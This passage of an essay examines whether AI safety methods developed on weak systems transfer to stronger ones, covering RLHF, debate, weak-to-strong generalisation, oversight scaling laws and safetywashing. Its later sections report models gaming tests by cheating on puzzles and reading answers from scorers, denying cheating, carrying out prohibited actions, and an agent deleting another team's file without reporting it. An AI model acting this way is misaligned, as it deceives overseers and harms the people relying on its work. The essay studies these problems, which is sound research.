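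| Molecular nanotechnology, 1999–2006 | No replicators | Calculations about untested machines | Replicators that cannot copy themselves in nature | No |

These cases suggest that a precise model of the threat matters more to safety work than having a built machine to study. Cryptographers produced a defence that people now use every day before the machine it guards against existed. Fermi's team could calculate how fast a reactor's chain reaction would grow before they had started one. The biologists working on recombinant DNA already had the technology, but they guarded against a danger that turned out to be slight.

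Nanotechnology shows that detailed calculations aren't enough. In 1992 Drexler published hundreds of pages of calculations about molecular machines, some more detailed than anything the Wrights had, but nobody had made the parts he was describing. Fermi relied on measurements of neutrons, and Shor relied on quantum mechanics, which physicists had been testing for decades. A model of a threat seems to help when experiments have already confirmed the theory behind it and when it describes what the safeguard acts on. Szilard's model only partly met the first condition in 1934, and it did not describe what his secrecy campaign acted on.

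People can use a safety mechanism before it has been shown to work. Nobody knows how well the Asilomar rules would have contained a dangerous organism, and the new encryption has not yet been tested by a quantum attack. Only the Wrights' controls and Fermi's control rods have been tested against the hazard they were designed for, and in both cases the designers had first practised on a weaker version of the machine that obeyed the same physics. Encryption is therefore the only evidence that a good model is enough by itself.

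AI research has precise models and working machines, but the models don't describe the machines well. AIXI is defined exactly, yet no one has shown that trained systems behave like it. Researchers can experiment on language models, but they have no theory that predicts what a larger one will do as well as Fermi could predict the effect of adding the next layer to his pile. They also have no equivalent of *k*, a single quantity they can measure in a harmless system and track as it approaches a known danger point. Littman's objection would be harder to answer if he had asked for such a quantity instead of an understanding of AGI in general.

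### How far the cases can be trusted

A handful of cases cannot show how often early safety work succeeds. These are not a random sample, and they are well known partly because something memorable came of them. Many engineers must have designed safeguards for machines that failed, and history books leave that work out, which makes early work look more successful than it was. AI Impacts looked for efforts with the features that sceptics attribute to AI safety and listed only four, of which three were by Szilard and the fourth was a novel by H. G. Wells. The list could be short because early efforts usually fail or because people rarely make them.

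A different bias, survivorship bias, affects arguments that AI will turn out safe because earlier technologies did. LeCun has cited old fears about printing and railways, which seem foolish today. But people still use printing and railways partly because they turned out to be safe enough to keep. If critics warned about a hundred inventions, and forty proved so dangerous that people gave them up, anyone who looked only at the sixty still in use would wrongly conclude that every warning was mistaken.

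LeCun's turbojet has the same problem, since he chose it knowing how well it had turned out. In 1930 someone interested in the future of flight might just as easily have asked about passenger airships. That October the British airship R101 crashed in France on its first overseas voyage, killing 48 of the 54 people on board. Britain abandoned its airship programme, so hardly anyone now thinks of comparing AI to airships.

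## Experiments on whether safety methods carry over to stronger AI

Arguments from aeroplanes or airships depend on which machine AI resembles. AI researchers can instead test Littman's objection on AI itself, by designing a safety method on a weak system and then trying it on a stronger one. If engineers can design a mechanism only for a machine they already understand, methods from weak systems should mostly fail on strong ones. The objection is weaker if the methods transfer, meaning that they keep working on the stronger systems.

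### Learning from people's choices

Many tasks are easy to recognise when done well but hard to express as a score. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, gave the example of a robot scrambling an egg. A programmer would have to define success in terms of the robot's sensor readings, and a careless definition could reward the wrong thing. They had the system learn the score from people instead, in three steps that run at the same time:

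1. The system tries things out, and a person watches two clips of its behaviour, each a second or two long, and picks the better one.
2. A separate neural network, called the reward model, learns to give higher scores to the clips people pick.
3. The system practises by reinforcement learning, using the reward model's scores as its reward.

The reward model has to turn choices into numbers. Let *R*(A) and *R*(B) be the total scores it gives to clips A and B. The method assumes that a person will prefer A with probability

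P(A over B) = e^*R*(A) / (e^*R*(A) + e^*R*(B))

The probability that a person prefers A depends only on the difference between the two scores. It is 50% if the scores are equal, 73% if A is one point ahead, and 88% if A is two points ahead. Training adjusts the reward model to make people's actual choices as probable as possible, by minimising the sum of −log P over all the comparisons. A choice that the model gave an 88% chance adds 0.13 to the sum, and one that it gave a 12% chance adds 2.1, so confident mistakes add the most. Because people sometimes press the wrong button, Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10% chance that any given answer was random.

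They tested the method on eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari video games. Each had a true score, which they hid from the system and used only to check the results. With 700 human comparisons per task, the robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the true score. The games needed about 5,500 comparisons each, with more mixed results. In Qbert, the system never got past the first level using human choices, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. In the driving game Enduro, it beat a standard program trained on the true score, because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking. They also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a task with no ready-made score, using 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time.

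Littman was working on the same problem. Christiano and colleagues cite a 2017 paper he co-wrote, in which a program learns only while a human trainer is giving feedback. They thought this would be impractical for Atari games because learning them takes thousands of hours of practice. They used a reward model in place of the person, so people had to judge less than 1% of what the system did.

In one test by Christiano and colleagues, people compared clips only at the start of training, so the reward model had no training data from the situations the system reached later. In Pong, the system sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, so it kept the same rally going indefinitely. They concluded that people have to keep giving feedback as the system changes.

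### From video games to language models

Christiano and colleagues published their method in the same month that researchers at Google published the transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's language models. Nobody had yet built a large language model of this kind, so using the method on one would be a real test of whether it transferred. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) did this five years later with OpenAI's GPT-3, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*.

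GPT-3 had learned to continue text rather than do what a user asks. When given a request in French for a short story about a time-travelling frog, it produced three more requests for stories. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, who wrote examples of good answers and then ranked the model's answers to the same prompt, four to nine at a time. The researchers split each ranking into pairs, 36 for a ranking of nine, and fitted a reward model to them with essentially the 2017 formula. They then trained GPT-3 to get high scores from the reward model and called the result InstructGPT.

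They also changed the training so that the model first learned from the written examples and then, during the last stage, lost reward for drifting away from what it had learned. The penalty for an answer was β × log(*p*/*p*₀), where *p* is the probability that the model now gives the answer, *p*₀ is that probability before the last stage, and β sets how strict the penalty is. If the model became ten times as likely to give some answer, it lost about 2.3β.

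Contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. On tasks that required using only the supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. InstructGPT was no less biased than GPT-3 on standard tests. The final training stage for the largest InstructGPT model used less than 2% of the computing power used to train GPT-3.

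InstructGPT also followed instructions in French and answered questions about computer code, although more than 96% of its training data was in English and little of it was code. Ouyang and colleagues did not measure these abilities systematically. Contractors who had provided none of the training data liked its answers about as much as those who had.

This is the best evidence in AI that a method designed on weak systems can work on much stronger ones. The networks that learned Pong and the network that learned to write stories had different designs and tasks, but the formula for learning from choices barely changed. Littman could reply that the engineers already had GPT-3 when they adapted the method, and that the method is more a way to make products useful than a safety mechanism. InstructGPT usually followed harmful instructions, and when told to be toxic it was more toxic than GPT-3.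 Ouyang and colleagues described their approach as improving current systems "instead of focusing abstractly on aligning AI systems that don't yet exist", and acknowledged that they were not facing the problems that arise only with superhuman systems.

The method is still in use in 2026, though language models now do some of the rating. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) says that developers rely heavily on ratings by human experts or other language models for tasks such as creative writing and designing experiments. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check the answer, so developers can reward correct answers directly.

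### Faults that appeared at scale

Some faults appeared only when researchers applied the method to large language models. Ouyang and colleagues found that a reward model with 175 billion parameters could be unstable in training, so they used one with 6 billion. Training on human choices also lowered the language model's scores on several standard language tests. They reversed most of this drop by also training it on ordinary text during that stage.

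InstructGPT also hedged too much. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball into a pumpkin at high speed, it answered that nobody could accurately predict the result. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that this happened because they had told contractors to reward humility. Written answers are harder to judge than Pong, where anyone can see who won the point. Raters can reward only what looks good to them, and the contractors agreed with one another just 73% of the time.

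The endless rally in Pong was an early case of a general problem that researchers call overoptimisation. The reward model captures what people want only imperfectly. As a system trains against it, the system's behaviour improves at first and then gets worse, while the reward model's score keeps rising.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured this with an artificial arrangement. A "gold-standard" reward model took the place of the people. Other reward models learned from its choices, and language models then trained against those copies. This let the researchers compare the copy's score with the gold score throughout. In the simplest version, the system writes several answers and submits the one the copy likes best. The gold score then follows the formula

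gold score = *d*(α − β*d*)

where *d* measures how far the system's answers have moved from those it gave originally, and α and β (unrelated to the penalty above) depend on the reward model. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, the gold score peaks at 2.5 when *d* is 5. By the time *d* reaches 10, all of the improvement has gone.

The values of α and β changed smoothly with the size of the reward model, so the researchers could predict the gold score. The gold score also peaked at about the same distance for larger language models as for smaller ones, with a similar gap between the two scores. As with *k* in Fermi's work, measurements on a small system therefore give information about a larger one. But Fermi could count neutrons in any pile, whereas the gold score exists only in the artificial experiment. When real people supply the choices, there is no perfect score to show when the peak has passed.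 The penalty for drifting, which Ouyang and colleagues had included partly to prevent overoptimisation, did not measurably improve the gold score for a given amount of drift.

Researchers were still working out these regularities in September 2026. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that the 2022 experiments varied the number of comparisons but did not produce an explicit law for its effect. It adds that the same rise and fall occurs in newer methods without a separate reward model.

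### Debate with a judge who knows less

Learning from choices works only if the person choosing can tell a good answer from a bad one. The 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* listed the shortage of human judgement as a research problem, which it called "scalable oversight". In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed a solution for systems that know more than their judges. Two AI systems answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A person decides which system gave the most true and useful information, and each system is trained to win. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

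Suppose the question is how many prime numbers there are below 1,000. The answer is 168, but the judge can only do simple sums and check whether a single number is prime. If Alice says 170, Bob asks her to split that total between the numbers below 500 and the rest. At least one of her two figures must be wrong, and Bob points to it. Alice then splits that half's count in the same way, and after about ten rounds they disagree about a single number, which the judge can check. A range of a million numbers would take only about twenty rounds. An honest Alice would win, because Bob could never find a false figure.

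Irving and colleagues proved a general version of this. A judge who can quickly check a proposed answer can handle problems in the class NP. The same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, which computer scientists believe is a much larger class, by listening to a perfectly played debate. PSPACE includes the problem of working out who wins a game of Go with a limit on the number of moves.

The original proof assumed that the honest debater could simulate another AI system for an exponential number of steps. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed new rules that require only a polynomial number. For a problem of size 50, that is roughly the difference between 2⁵⁰ steps (about a quadrillion) and 50² (2,500). These proofs still treat the judge as a reliable algorithm. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) considers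 the case where a person does the checking and may make mistakes.

In 2018, no language model could argue well enough to test debate as a safety method, so Irving and colleagues used pictures of handwritten digits. The judge, a small neural network, saw only six pixels of each picture. When the pixels were random, it named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When an honest debater and a liar chose three pixels each, and the liar had to commit to a false answer in advance, the judge sided with the honest debater 88.9% of the time. That figure fell to 74.4% when the liar did not have to commit.

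Debate is therefore an example of the kind of work Littman called futile, because it is a specific safety mechanism that was proposed before anyone had the system it was meant for. AI systems that can argue in English arrived within a few years, so researchers have been able to find out whether debate works.

### Debates between language models

The results so far are mixed. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews the earlier tests. In 2022, short debates did not help people answer hard questions about a passage they had too little time to read in full. In tests from 2023 onward, debate did better than a single AI adviser when the debaters could quote from a passage hidden from the judge. When nothing was hidden, debate did not consistently do better than a judge answering alone, so some of the benefit may have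 come from the quotations. Elasky and colleagues add that in some of these tests the single adviser had to defend a wrong answer half the time, which made it look worse than it would be in practice.

Elasky and colleagues removed both of these advantages. A strong model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual puzzle, and a weaker judge that could see the whole problem decided whether the solution was right. In the debates, a critic also examined the solution and was free to agree with it. The researchers scored each judge from 0 to 100 on how well it recognised both correct and incorrect solutions.

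| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Change when a critic took part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 (+7.3 with simpler instructions) |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4, within chance |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2, within chance |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 |

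Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at spotting errors and the judge checked the critic's claims for itself. The gpt-oss judge did less checking when a critic was present. It had worked through the problem itself in 67–82% of the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed without a critic, and in only 16–31% of those with one. The three pairs that benefited were the most capable of the five, which is encouraging for using debate on stronger systems, but five pairs are too few to separate the effect of capability from the effect of checking.

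Elasky and colleagues also found that further rounds of argument added no benefit beyond that of a single criticism. This fits poorly with the 2018 theory, in which a weak judge can settle very hard problems because the debaters narrow the disagreement with each round. Longer debates might still help during training, which the experiment did not cover.

Carro and colleagues tested people as well as AI judges. Their 507 participants answered questions about little-known scientific and technological developments, and the researchers arranged for about half to start with a false belief about the topic. Participants chose between two statements before and after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. A single adviser did not help (accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%). When several people judged each debate and the more confident judges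 were given more weight, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

These gains look smaller when compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. Debate raised individual judges from below that level to slightly above it, which is still far from reliable supervision. Results varied among AI judges. In one setting, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although the fall could be due to chance.

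Researchers have also begun to train models through debate. Carro and colleagues credit Zachary Kenton and others with the first evidence, in 2026, that this leads to less reward hacking than training on ordinary AI ratings. But *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using debate or similar methods in its products.

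*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, 2025) sets out what a company would have to show before relying on debate to keep an AI honest when it does research. The AI must be good at debating, and doing well in debates must mean that it is mostly honest. It must also stay honest once in use, and people must use it only where they can tolerate some errors. Experiments on judges' accuracy mainly help to show whether an AI that wins debates is honest. Whether people can tolerate errors depends on the setting, as Littman would expect.

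### Weak teachers and strong students

Debate is meant to make the judge better. Other researchers leave the supervisor weak and look for ways to help the strong system learn more than the supervisor knows. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI studied this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). Nobody could test people supervising a superhuman AI, so the researchers used a small language model in place of the people and a large one in place of the AI.

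They first trained the small model on a task using correct answers. The small model then labelled new examples, making some mistakes, and the large model trained on those labels. Finally, they trained another copy of the large model on correct answers, to find out how well it could have done. They reported the share of the gap that the large model had recovered:

share recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

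If the teacher scores 60%, the student 70% and the copy trained on correct answers 80%, the student has recovered half of the 20-point gap. A student that only reproduced its teacher's answers would also score 60% and recover none of the gap.

The students nearly always did better than their teachers. When a model at the level of GPT-2, from 2019, taught GPT-4 on standard language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap. Burns and colleagues think this happens because the large model had already learned how to do the task in its earlier training, so the labels only have to indicate which task people want.

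Performance varied a lot by task. On chess puzzles, students recovered over 40% when the teacher was only a little weaker, but almost nothing with the weakest teachers. They usually recovered about 10% when predicting which of two ChatGPT answers people would prefer. Reward models do this last task, so the method companies use most had the worst result. Burns and colleagues concluded that learning from human choices would probably work poorly on superhuman models without further research.

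Larger students recovered more of the gap on language tasks but less of it in chess. A researcher who had studied only one of these and used its trend to predict how a stronger model would do on the other would have been wrong.

Burns and colleagues got much better results on language tasks by rewarding the student for being confident in its own answer, even when the teacher disagreed. With the weakest teacher and the strongest student, the share recovered rose from about 25% to nearly 80%. With smaller students, the change made results slightly worse. Anyone who had tested it only on small models might have rejected it, so tests on weak systems can lead researchers to reject a good method as well as accept a bad one. Training in stages, with each model teaching a slightly larger one, helped in chess but did little on language tasks and nothing for predicting preferences.

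Burns and colleagues gave two reasons why their results could be too optimistic. Future models may be very good at predicting what people will say, so they may copy human mistakes more readily than GPT-4 copied GPT-2's. GPT-4 had also read a lot of human writing about tasks like those in the tests, whereas no one has written down how to do superhuman tasks. They added that "we do not yet know how superhuman models will be built", which is close to Littman's premise. They continued anyway, intending to change the experiment as they learned more.

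Later research has helped to explain when weak supervision is enough. According to *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), a theoretical study, the main limits come from the quality of the teacher and the goal of the training, and a student trained for too long starts to learn its teacher's errors. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) looked at models that learn to reason from few examples, unreliable rewards or rewards they generate themselves. Models whose reward rose slowly went on to do well on new problems, while those that quickly reached the maximum had mostly memorised. The researchers could predict which would happen by checking, before this training began, whether a model's written reasoning supported its answers. Engineers can make this kind of check on a new model before they rely on the method.

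### How oversight changes with the gap

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, asked how quickly oversight gets worse as the system becomes stronger than its overseer. They had language models play four games in which one side, the Guard, tries to catch or stop the other, which they called Houdini. They rated the models with Elo scores, the system chess players use. If the Guard's rating is *G* and Houdini's is *H*, the Guard wins with probability

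1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400))

With equal ratings, each side wins half the time. A Guard rated 400 points below its opponent wins one game in eleven.

Each model had a separate rating for each side of each game. Engels and colleagues compared these ratings with the model's general ability, measured by its rating on a public site where people vote for the better of two answers. A model that gains 100 points in general ability may gain more or less than that in a particular game. The Guards improved faster than their opponents in three games, including debate, where the Guard was the judge, but more slowly in a game about finding faults hidden in computer code.

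They then estimated how well oversight would work in stages, where a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Every stage has to succeed. If each has a 90% chance, five stages together have a 59% chance, so adding stages helps only if it makes each one much easier. For a total gap of 400 points in general ability, the best number of stages gave these estimates:

- 13.5% in Mafia, a party game in which players try to identify a hidden killer
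- 10.0% in finding hidden faults in code
- 9.4% in a war game where an AI tries to escape from a fictional company
- 51.7% in debate

The much higher figure for debate is not directly comparable to the others, because a judge who picks a side at random is right 50% of the time, while random play almost never wins the other games. Engels and colleagues also found that the rates fall further as the overseen system gets stronger. They note that American regulators require aircraft to have fewer than one fatality per 100,000 hours of flight, and none of these estimates is close to that standard.

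The estimates come from lines fitted to the behaviour of models available by early 2025. Those models played dishonest roles because they were instructed to, and a model that had learned during training to deceive might behave differently. Engels and colleagues also had to simplify the games, and the faults hidden in the code were often obvious to people.

Even so, these experiments suggest asking how far safety methods transfer, rather than whether they do. The methods often work across a small gap in capability and become less reliable as it widens. Littman's comparison doesn't account for this, because an airbag designer either has a car or does not. For AI, much depends on how far the first AGI is ahead of the strongest system that people already trust. If progress is gradual, as Littman expects, each gap may be small enough for overseers to keep up. A sudden jump would leave them with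 methods that nobody had tested across so large a gap.

### Safety scores that rise with capability

A safety method may also seem to transfer when the model has simply become more capable. *Safetywashing* (2024), by Ren and colleagues, compared dozens of models' scores on safety benchmarks with their general knowledge and reasoning. These benchmarks are standard tests of properties such as honesty or resistance to misuse. Many of the safety scores closely tracked general capability and the computing power used in training. A company could therefore train a larger model and present its higher safety score as progress on safety, which is the practice the title refers to.

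If ten models, each larger than the last, improve steadily from 40% to 85% on a test of truthfulness, and their scores on a general knowledge test rise in the same way, the next model will probably score close to 90% on truthfulness without any safety research. The improvement may still be real, since a model that knows more makes fewer false statements by mistake. But the test doesn't show whether a particular safety technique helped, or whether the model would be truthful when it had a reason not to be.

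Ren and colleagues proposed restricting the term "AI safety research" to goals that measurements show to be separable from general capability. This distinction helps in judging Littman's objection, because early research is most likely to be wasted on problems that shrink as models become more capable, and people can reasonably leave those until later. Early research has more to contribute on problems that stay the same or grow, since more capable models will not solve them by themselves.

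A drawback of the definition is that it could exclude work that makes AI both safer and more capable. For example, learning from human preferences reduced how often InstructGPT made things up and also made it much more useful.

The other experiments can be judged by the same standard. Ouyang and colleagues compared models of the same size with and without training on human choices, so size cannot explain the difference. People even preferred the smallest InstructGPT model's answers to those of a GPT-3 more than 100 times larger. On a test of truthfulness, though, the smallest InstructGPT model did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size, while the larger ones did better, so testing only the smallest would have led to the wrong conclusion. Burns and colleagues allowed for capability by comparing each student with the same model trained on correct answers. In the games that Engels and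 colleagues studied, more capable models play better on both sides, so a Guard's rising score means little for safety unless the Guard improves faster than its opponent.

### From existing models to AGI

Nearly all of these experiments compare systems of the same kind. The large and small models that Burns and colleagues used shared a basic design and the same training text, and the players in the oversight games were all language models. Such experiments can show whether a method still works on larger models, but they give much less information about whether it would work if engineers changed how they build AI, which was Gauthier's worry. Learning from human choices has worked across one such change, from the game-playing networks of 2017 to GPT-3, but one case is only weak evidence that it would work after another.

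The experiments also depended on someone knowing the right answer. Burns and colleagues could tell that GPT-4 had outperformed its teacher because they had the correct labels, and Carro and colleagues knew which statement was true. When a system goes beyond what any person can check, researchers can no longer test a method this way. They can prepare by hiding answers they know, as all of these experiments did, but they have to assume that the system treats those questions the same way as questions whose answers no one can check.

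A successful test should therefore reassure us more if AGI is likely to resemble today's models. Suppose a method has passed every test on existing models, so that it has an 80% chance of working on an AGI that resembles them and a 10% chance of working on one that does not. Someone who thinks there is a 70% chance that AGI will resemble today's models should give the method a 59% chance of working. Someone who shares Littman's doubts about prosaic AGI, and thinks there is only a 10% chance of this resemblance, should give the method a 17% chance. More tests on language models could raise the 80% figure, but they would do little to settle the disagreement over whether AGI will resemble those models.

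## What released AI systems show about the objection

The most common reply to Littman points to the AI that people already use, so it too depends on how closely AGI will resemble today's models. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy reject the airbag comparison because "we already have AI which engages with the world today". They conclude that innovation and safety form "an ongoing spectrum", in which people work on both together rather than leaving safety until the end. Some of this AI is already in cars. In the interview *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun says that automatic emergency brakes use neural networks, and he credits them with cutting frontal collisions by 40%.

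The continuity reply succeeds only if each AI system resembles the one before it closely enough for the lessons to carry over. A carriage maker in 1880 could learn from vehicles already on the road about wheels and brakes, which cars still have, but not about petrol fires. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy don't argue that AI systems are similar enough, and elsewhere in their survey they cast doubt on it. They warn that a discovery could suddenly produce an AI that improves itself. They also dispute a 2019 remark by Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, who expected AI systems to fail in smaller ways before failing in ways that could cause human extinction, and expected people to learn from the smaller failures. If AI can advance suddenly, studying today's systems may reveal little about the ones that matter most.

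### Google DeepMind and OpenAI on continuity

Shah has since helped develop a fuller version of the reply at Google DeepMind. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) plan for harms serious enough to damage humanity as a whole. They rely on "approximate continuity", the assumption that general AI ability will not take large jumps as long as inputs such as computing power and research effort grow gradually. They think that if AI did go in a single step from chatbots to a system that made all human work obsolete, developers would very probably have missed some major problem. They don't expect such a step, because AI progress so far has not looked that abrupt.

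Shah and colleagues' assumption still allows very fast progress. Suppose six equal steps in ability separate today's models from AGI. The first takes a year, and each later step takes half as long as the last because AI does more of the research. The sixth step then takes about 11 days, and all six take less than two years. Developers could still test each system before building the next, but by the end they would have almost no time to act on what they found. Shah and colleagues accept that AI may therefore have to do some of the safety work.

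If continuity holds, developers can try their methods on each new model and see which assumptions fail as models become more capable. They can also prepare for the next few increases in scale without a method that would work on an arbitrarily capable system. Shah and colleagues think powerful AI could plausibly arrive by 2030, so they want "anytime" methods, which a company could deploy quickly. They mostly chose methods that fit how companies already train models, because it is unclear whether methods with stronger theoretical guarantees will be ready in time.

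They propose two lines of defence. Developers try to train the model well, with other AI systems helping people to judge its answers. In case that fails, they also restrict what the model can reach and monitor what it does, as a company might with an employee it doesn't trust. Restricting access requires much less understanding of the model than training it does. An engineer can block a model's access to a bank's computers without knowing how the model works, although a capable model may find a way around the restriction.

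Shah and colleagues acknowledge that people have to prepare for the gravest harms before they have clear evidence of the abilities that would cause them. This "evidence dilemma" is much like Littman's objection. They respond by narrowing the problem to models that learn in broadly the current way and match the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, leaving the new risks of superintelligence to future research. For AGI, they therefore reject Littman's advice to wait, but they follow something like it for superintelligence.

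OpenAI came to a similar view after holding the opposite one, according to its 2025 statement *How we think about safety and alignment*. It used to expect AGI to arrive in a single moment, when AI would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. To practise for that moment, it treated weak systems with far more caution than they seemed to need, and in 2019 it initially withheld GPT-2, an early text generator. It now expects the first AGI to be one step in a gradual progression of increasingly useful systems. It releases models in stages so that people can learn from each one before the next arrives. But it warns that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later systems and training methods.

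*A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*, written for MIRI, criticizes OpenAI for not making clear what it meant by "continuous" and for relying on unproven assumptions, which it says the company should take responsibility for proving. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz warned of phase changes between models, after which earlier precautions stop working or no longer match the threat. Ability can rise smoothly while the danger changes abruptly. Similarly, an engineer could heat a sealed tank of water one degree at a time and find nothing wrong up to 99 °C, but the tank might still burst once the water boiled and the steam had nowhere to go.

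### The five problems of 2016

Past predictions offer one way to test the continuity reply. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, described five ways in which a machine-learning system might cause an accident, at a time when the best-known AI systems played games and labelled photographs. This was the work that Littman thought would not help with AGI. They found the public discussion of superintelligence needlessly speculative, and used a fictional office-cleaning robot as their example:

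- Negative side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room.
- Reward hacking: its reward depends on seeing no mess, so it disables its own vision.
- Scalable oversight: it cannot ask people about every object before throwing it away, so it has to learn from occasional answers.
- Safe exploration: it experiments with ways of mopping and puts a wet mop in an electrical outlet.
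- Distributional shift: it applies habits from the office on a factory floor, where they are dangerous.

Ten years later, the vase has a close counterpart in software. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes a test by the AI safety company Gray Swan in which an AI agent had to free up space in a shared store of files. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion. Users describe similar accidents outside tests. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of agents misbehaving, 622 of which involve destructive actions. Nobody has verified the reports, and people are more likely to post about a deleted database than about an agent that worked properly, so the collection cannot show how common such accidents are.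 It rates about four-fifths of the incidents as negligible or minor and 121 as severe.

Companies face the oversight problem whenever a model produces more work than people can read. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that developers usually have another AI judge whether a model's actions fit a written set of principles. He also discusses distributional shift, which he calls generalisation, and considers it the fundamental challenge in giving AI the right aims. As models become more capable, they work in situations less and less like those in their training.

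OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes letting some staff use a model that the company had trained to keep working on a task for a long time. The model failed in ways that earlier tests had not revealed. OpenAI suspended access, wrote new tests based on the failures, improved the training, and added monitoring of the model's whole sequence of actions before restoring access. Littman could point out that the earlier tests missed these failures, but OpenAI found them during limited use and had time to respond, as the continuity reply predicts.

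Safe exploration is the loosest match. The robot with the mop learned by experimenting in a real office, whereas companies mostly train language models in simulated settings they can reset. The user reports include 84 cases of "excessive exploration", but these involve finished products.

The list's categories are broad, and researchers had already seen several of the problems in simpler programs, so it is not a remarkable prediction. Amodei and colleagues did better at explaining why the problems would grow. They suggested that reward hacking had received little attention because an agent may need to be quite sophisticated to do it dangerously. They also expected systems that act directly on the world to do more harm than systems that only advise people.

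Their proposed remedies have fared less well. To prevent side effects, they considered reducing an agent's reward in proportion to how much it changes its surroundings. In the simplest version, the agent would also try to stop other people from changing anything. A better version compares the outcome with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing, but doing nothing is not always safe, for example when a robot is carrying a heavy box. They also considered penalising influence, measured in bits by how far an agent's actions determine what happens next. This measure ignores how important the effects are, so a button with two settings counts as one bit whether it controls a lamp or the electricity supply to a million homes.

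Pachocki describes two main ways developers now train models to behave well. They reward actions that fit written principles, and they build on good behaviour the model has already learned from text. Neither method penalises impact or influence. The 2016 list has held up better than most of the mechanisms proposed alongside it, although learning from human preferences has lasted. This fits Littman's view that scoping is worthwhile before anyone understands AGI but designing mechanisms is not.

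### Reward hacking, from Tetris to teams of agents

Reward hacking has the longest record of the five problems. In 2013 the programmer Tom Murphy wrote a program that played old Nintendo games by trying to increase certain numbers in the console's memory. In Tetris, it paused the game just before losing and left it paused.

In December 2016, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei of OpenAI described a program that had learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course but no direct reward for finishing. The program found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and keep hitting three targets as they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, yet it scored about 20% more than human players on average. The next year, researchers used people's choices to train a simulated robot hand to grasp an object. The hand instead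 learned to hover between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping the object.

Language models began to do this with computer code. In June 2025 the research organisation METR reported that OpenAI's o3, when asked to write a faster program, had found the correct answer stored in the scoring software and returned it as the program's output.

*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, July 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity puzzles, in which a model has to find a hidden piece of text called a flag. With ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the time, but 37.1% of those passes involved cheating, such as looking up a published solution. The models therefore passed without cheating only 26.1% of the time. The pass rate alone would have overstated their ability by more than half.

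Kouremetis then instructed the models to solve the puzzles legitimately. The strictest version listed the forbidden methods and warned that cheating would mean automatic failure. This reduced the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. But eight models still passed some puzzles by cheating, and the instructions sometimes increased cheating by four models. The models also searched the web less and probed the testing equipment more.

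Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five leading models, and all five cheated without any prompting, according to Constantin (2026) in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. Most would not admit it when asked. AISI counted a model as cheating if it went outside the scope of a task or did something the rules expressly prohibited. It used an AI monitor to find the cheating and warned that it may have missed some cases. GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions and then carried them out anyway, The Decoder reported in *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

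The boat-racing program had no information about what its designers wanted except the score, so a better scoring rule would have solved the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol, by contrast, had the rules in writing and could discuss them. Amodei and colleagues had defined reward hacking as a result of choosing the wrong objective. That definition still fits the training, in which a model may earn rewards for passing a test by any means, but telling a finished model the right objective is not enough to prevent reward hacking.

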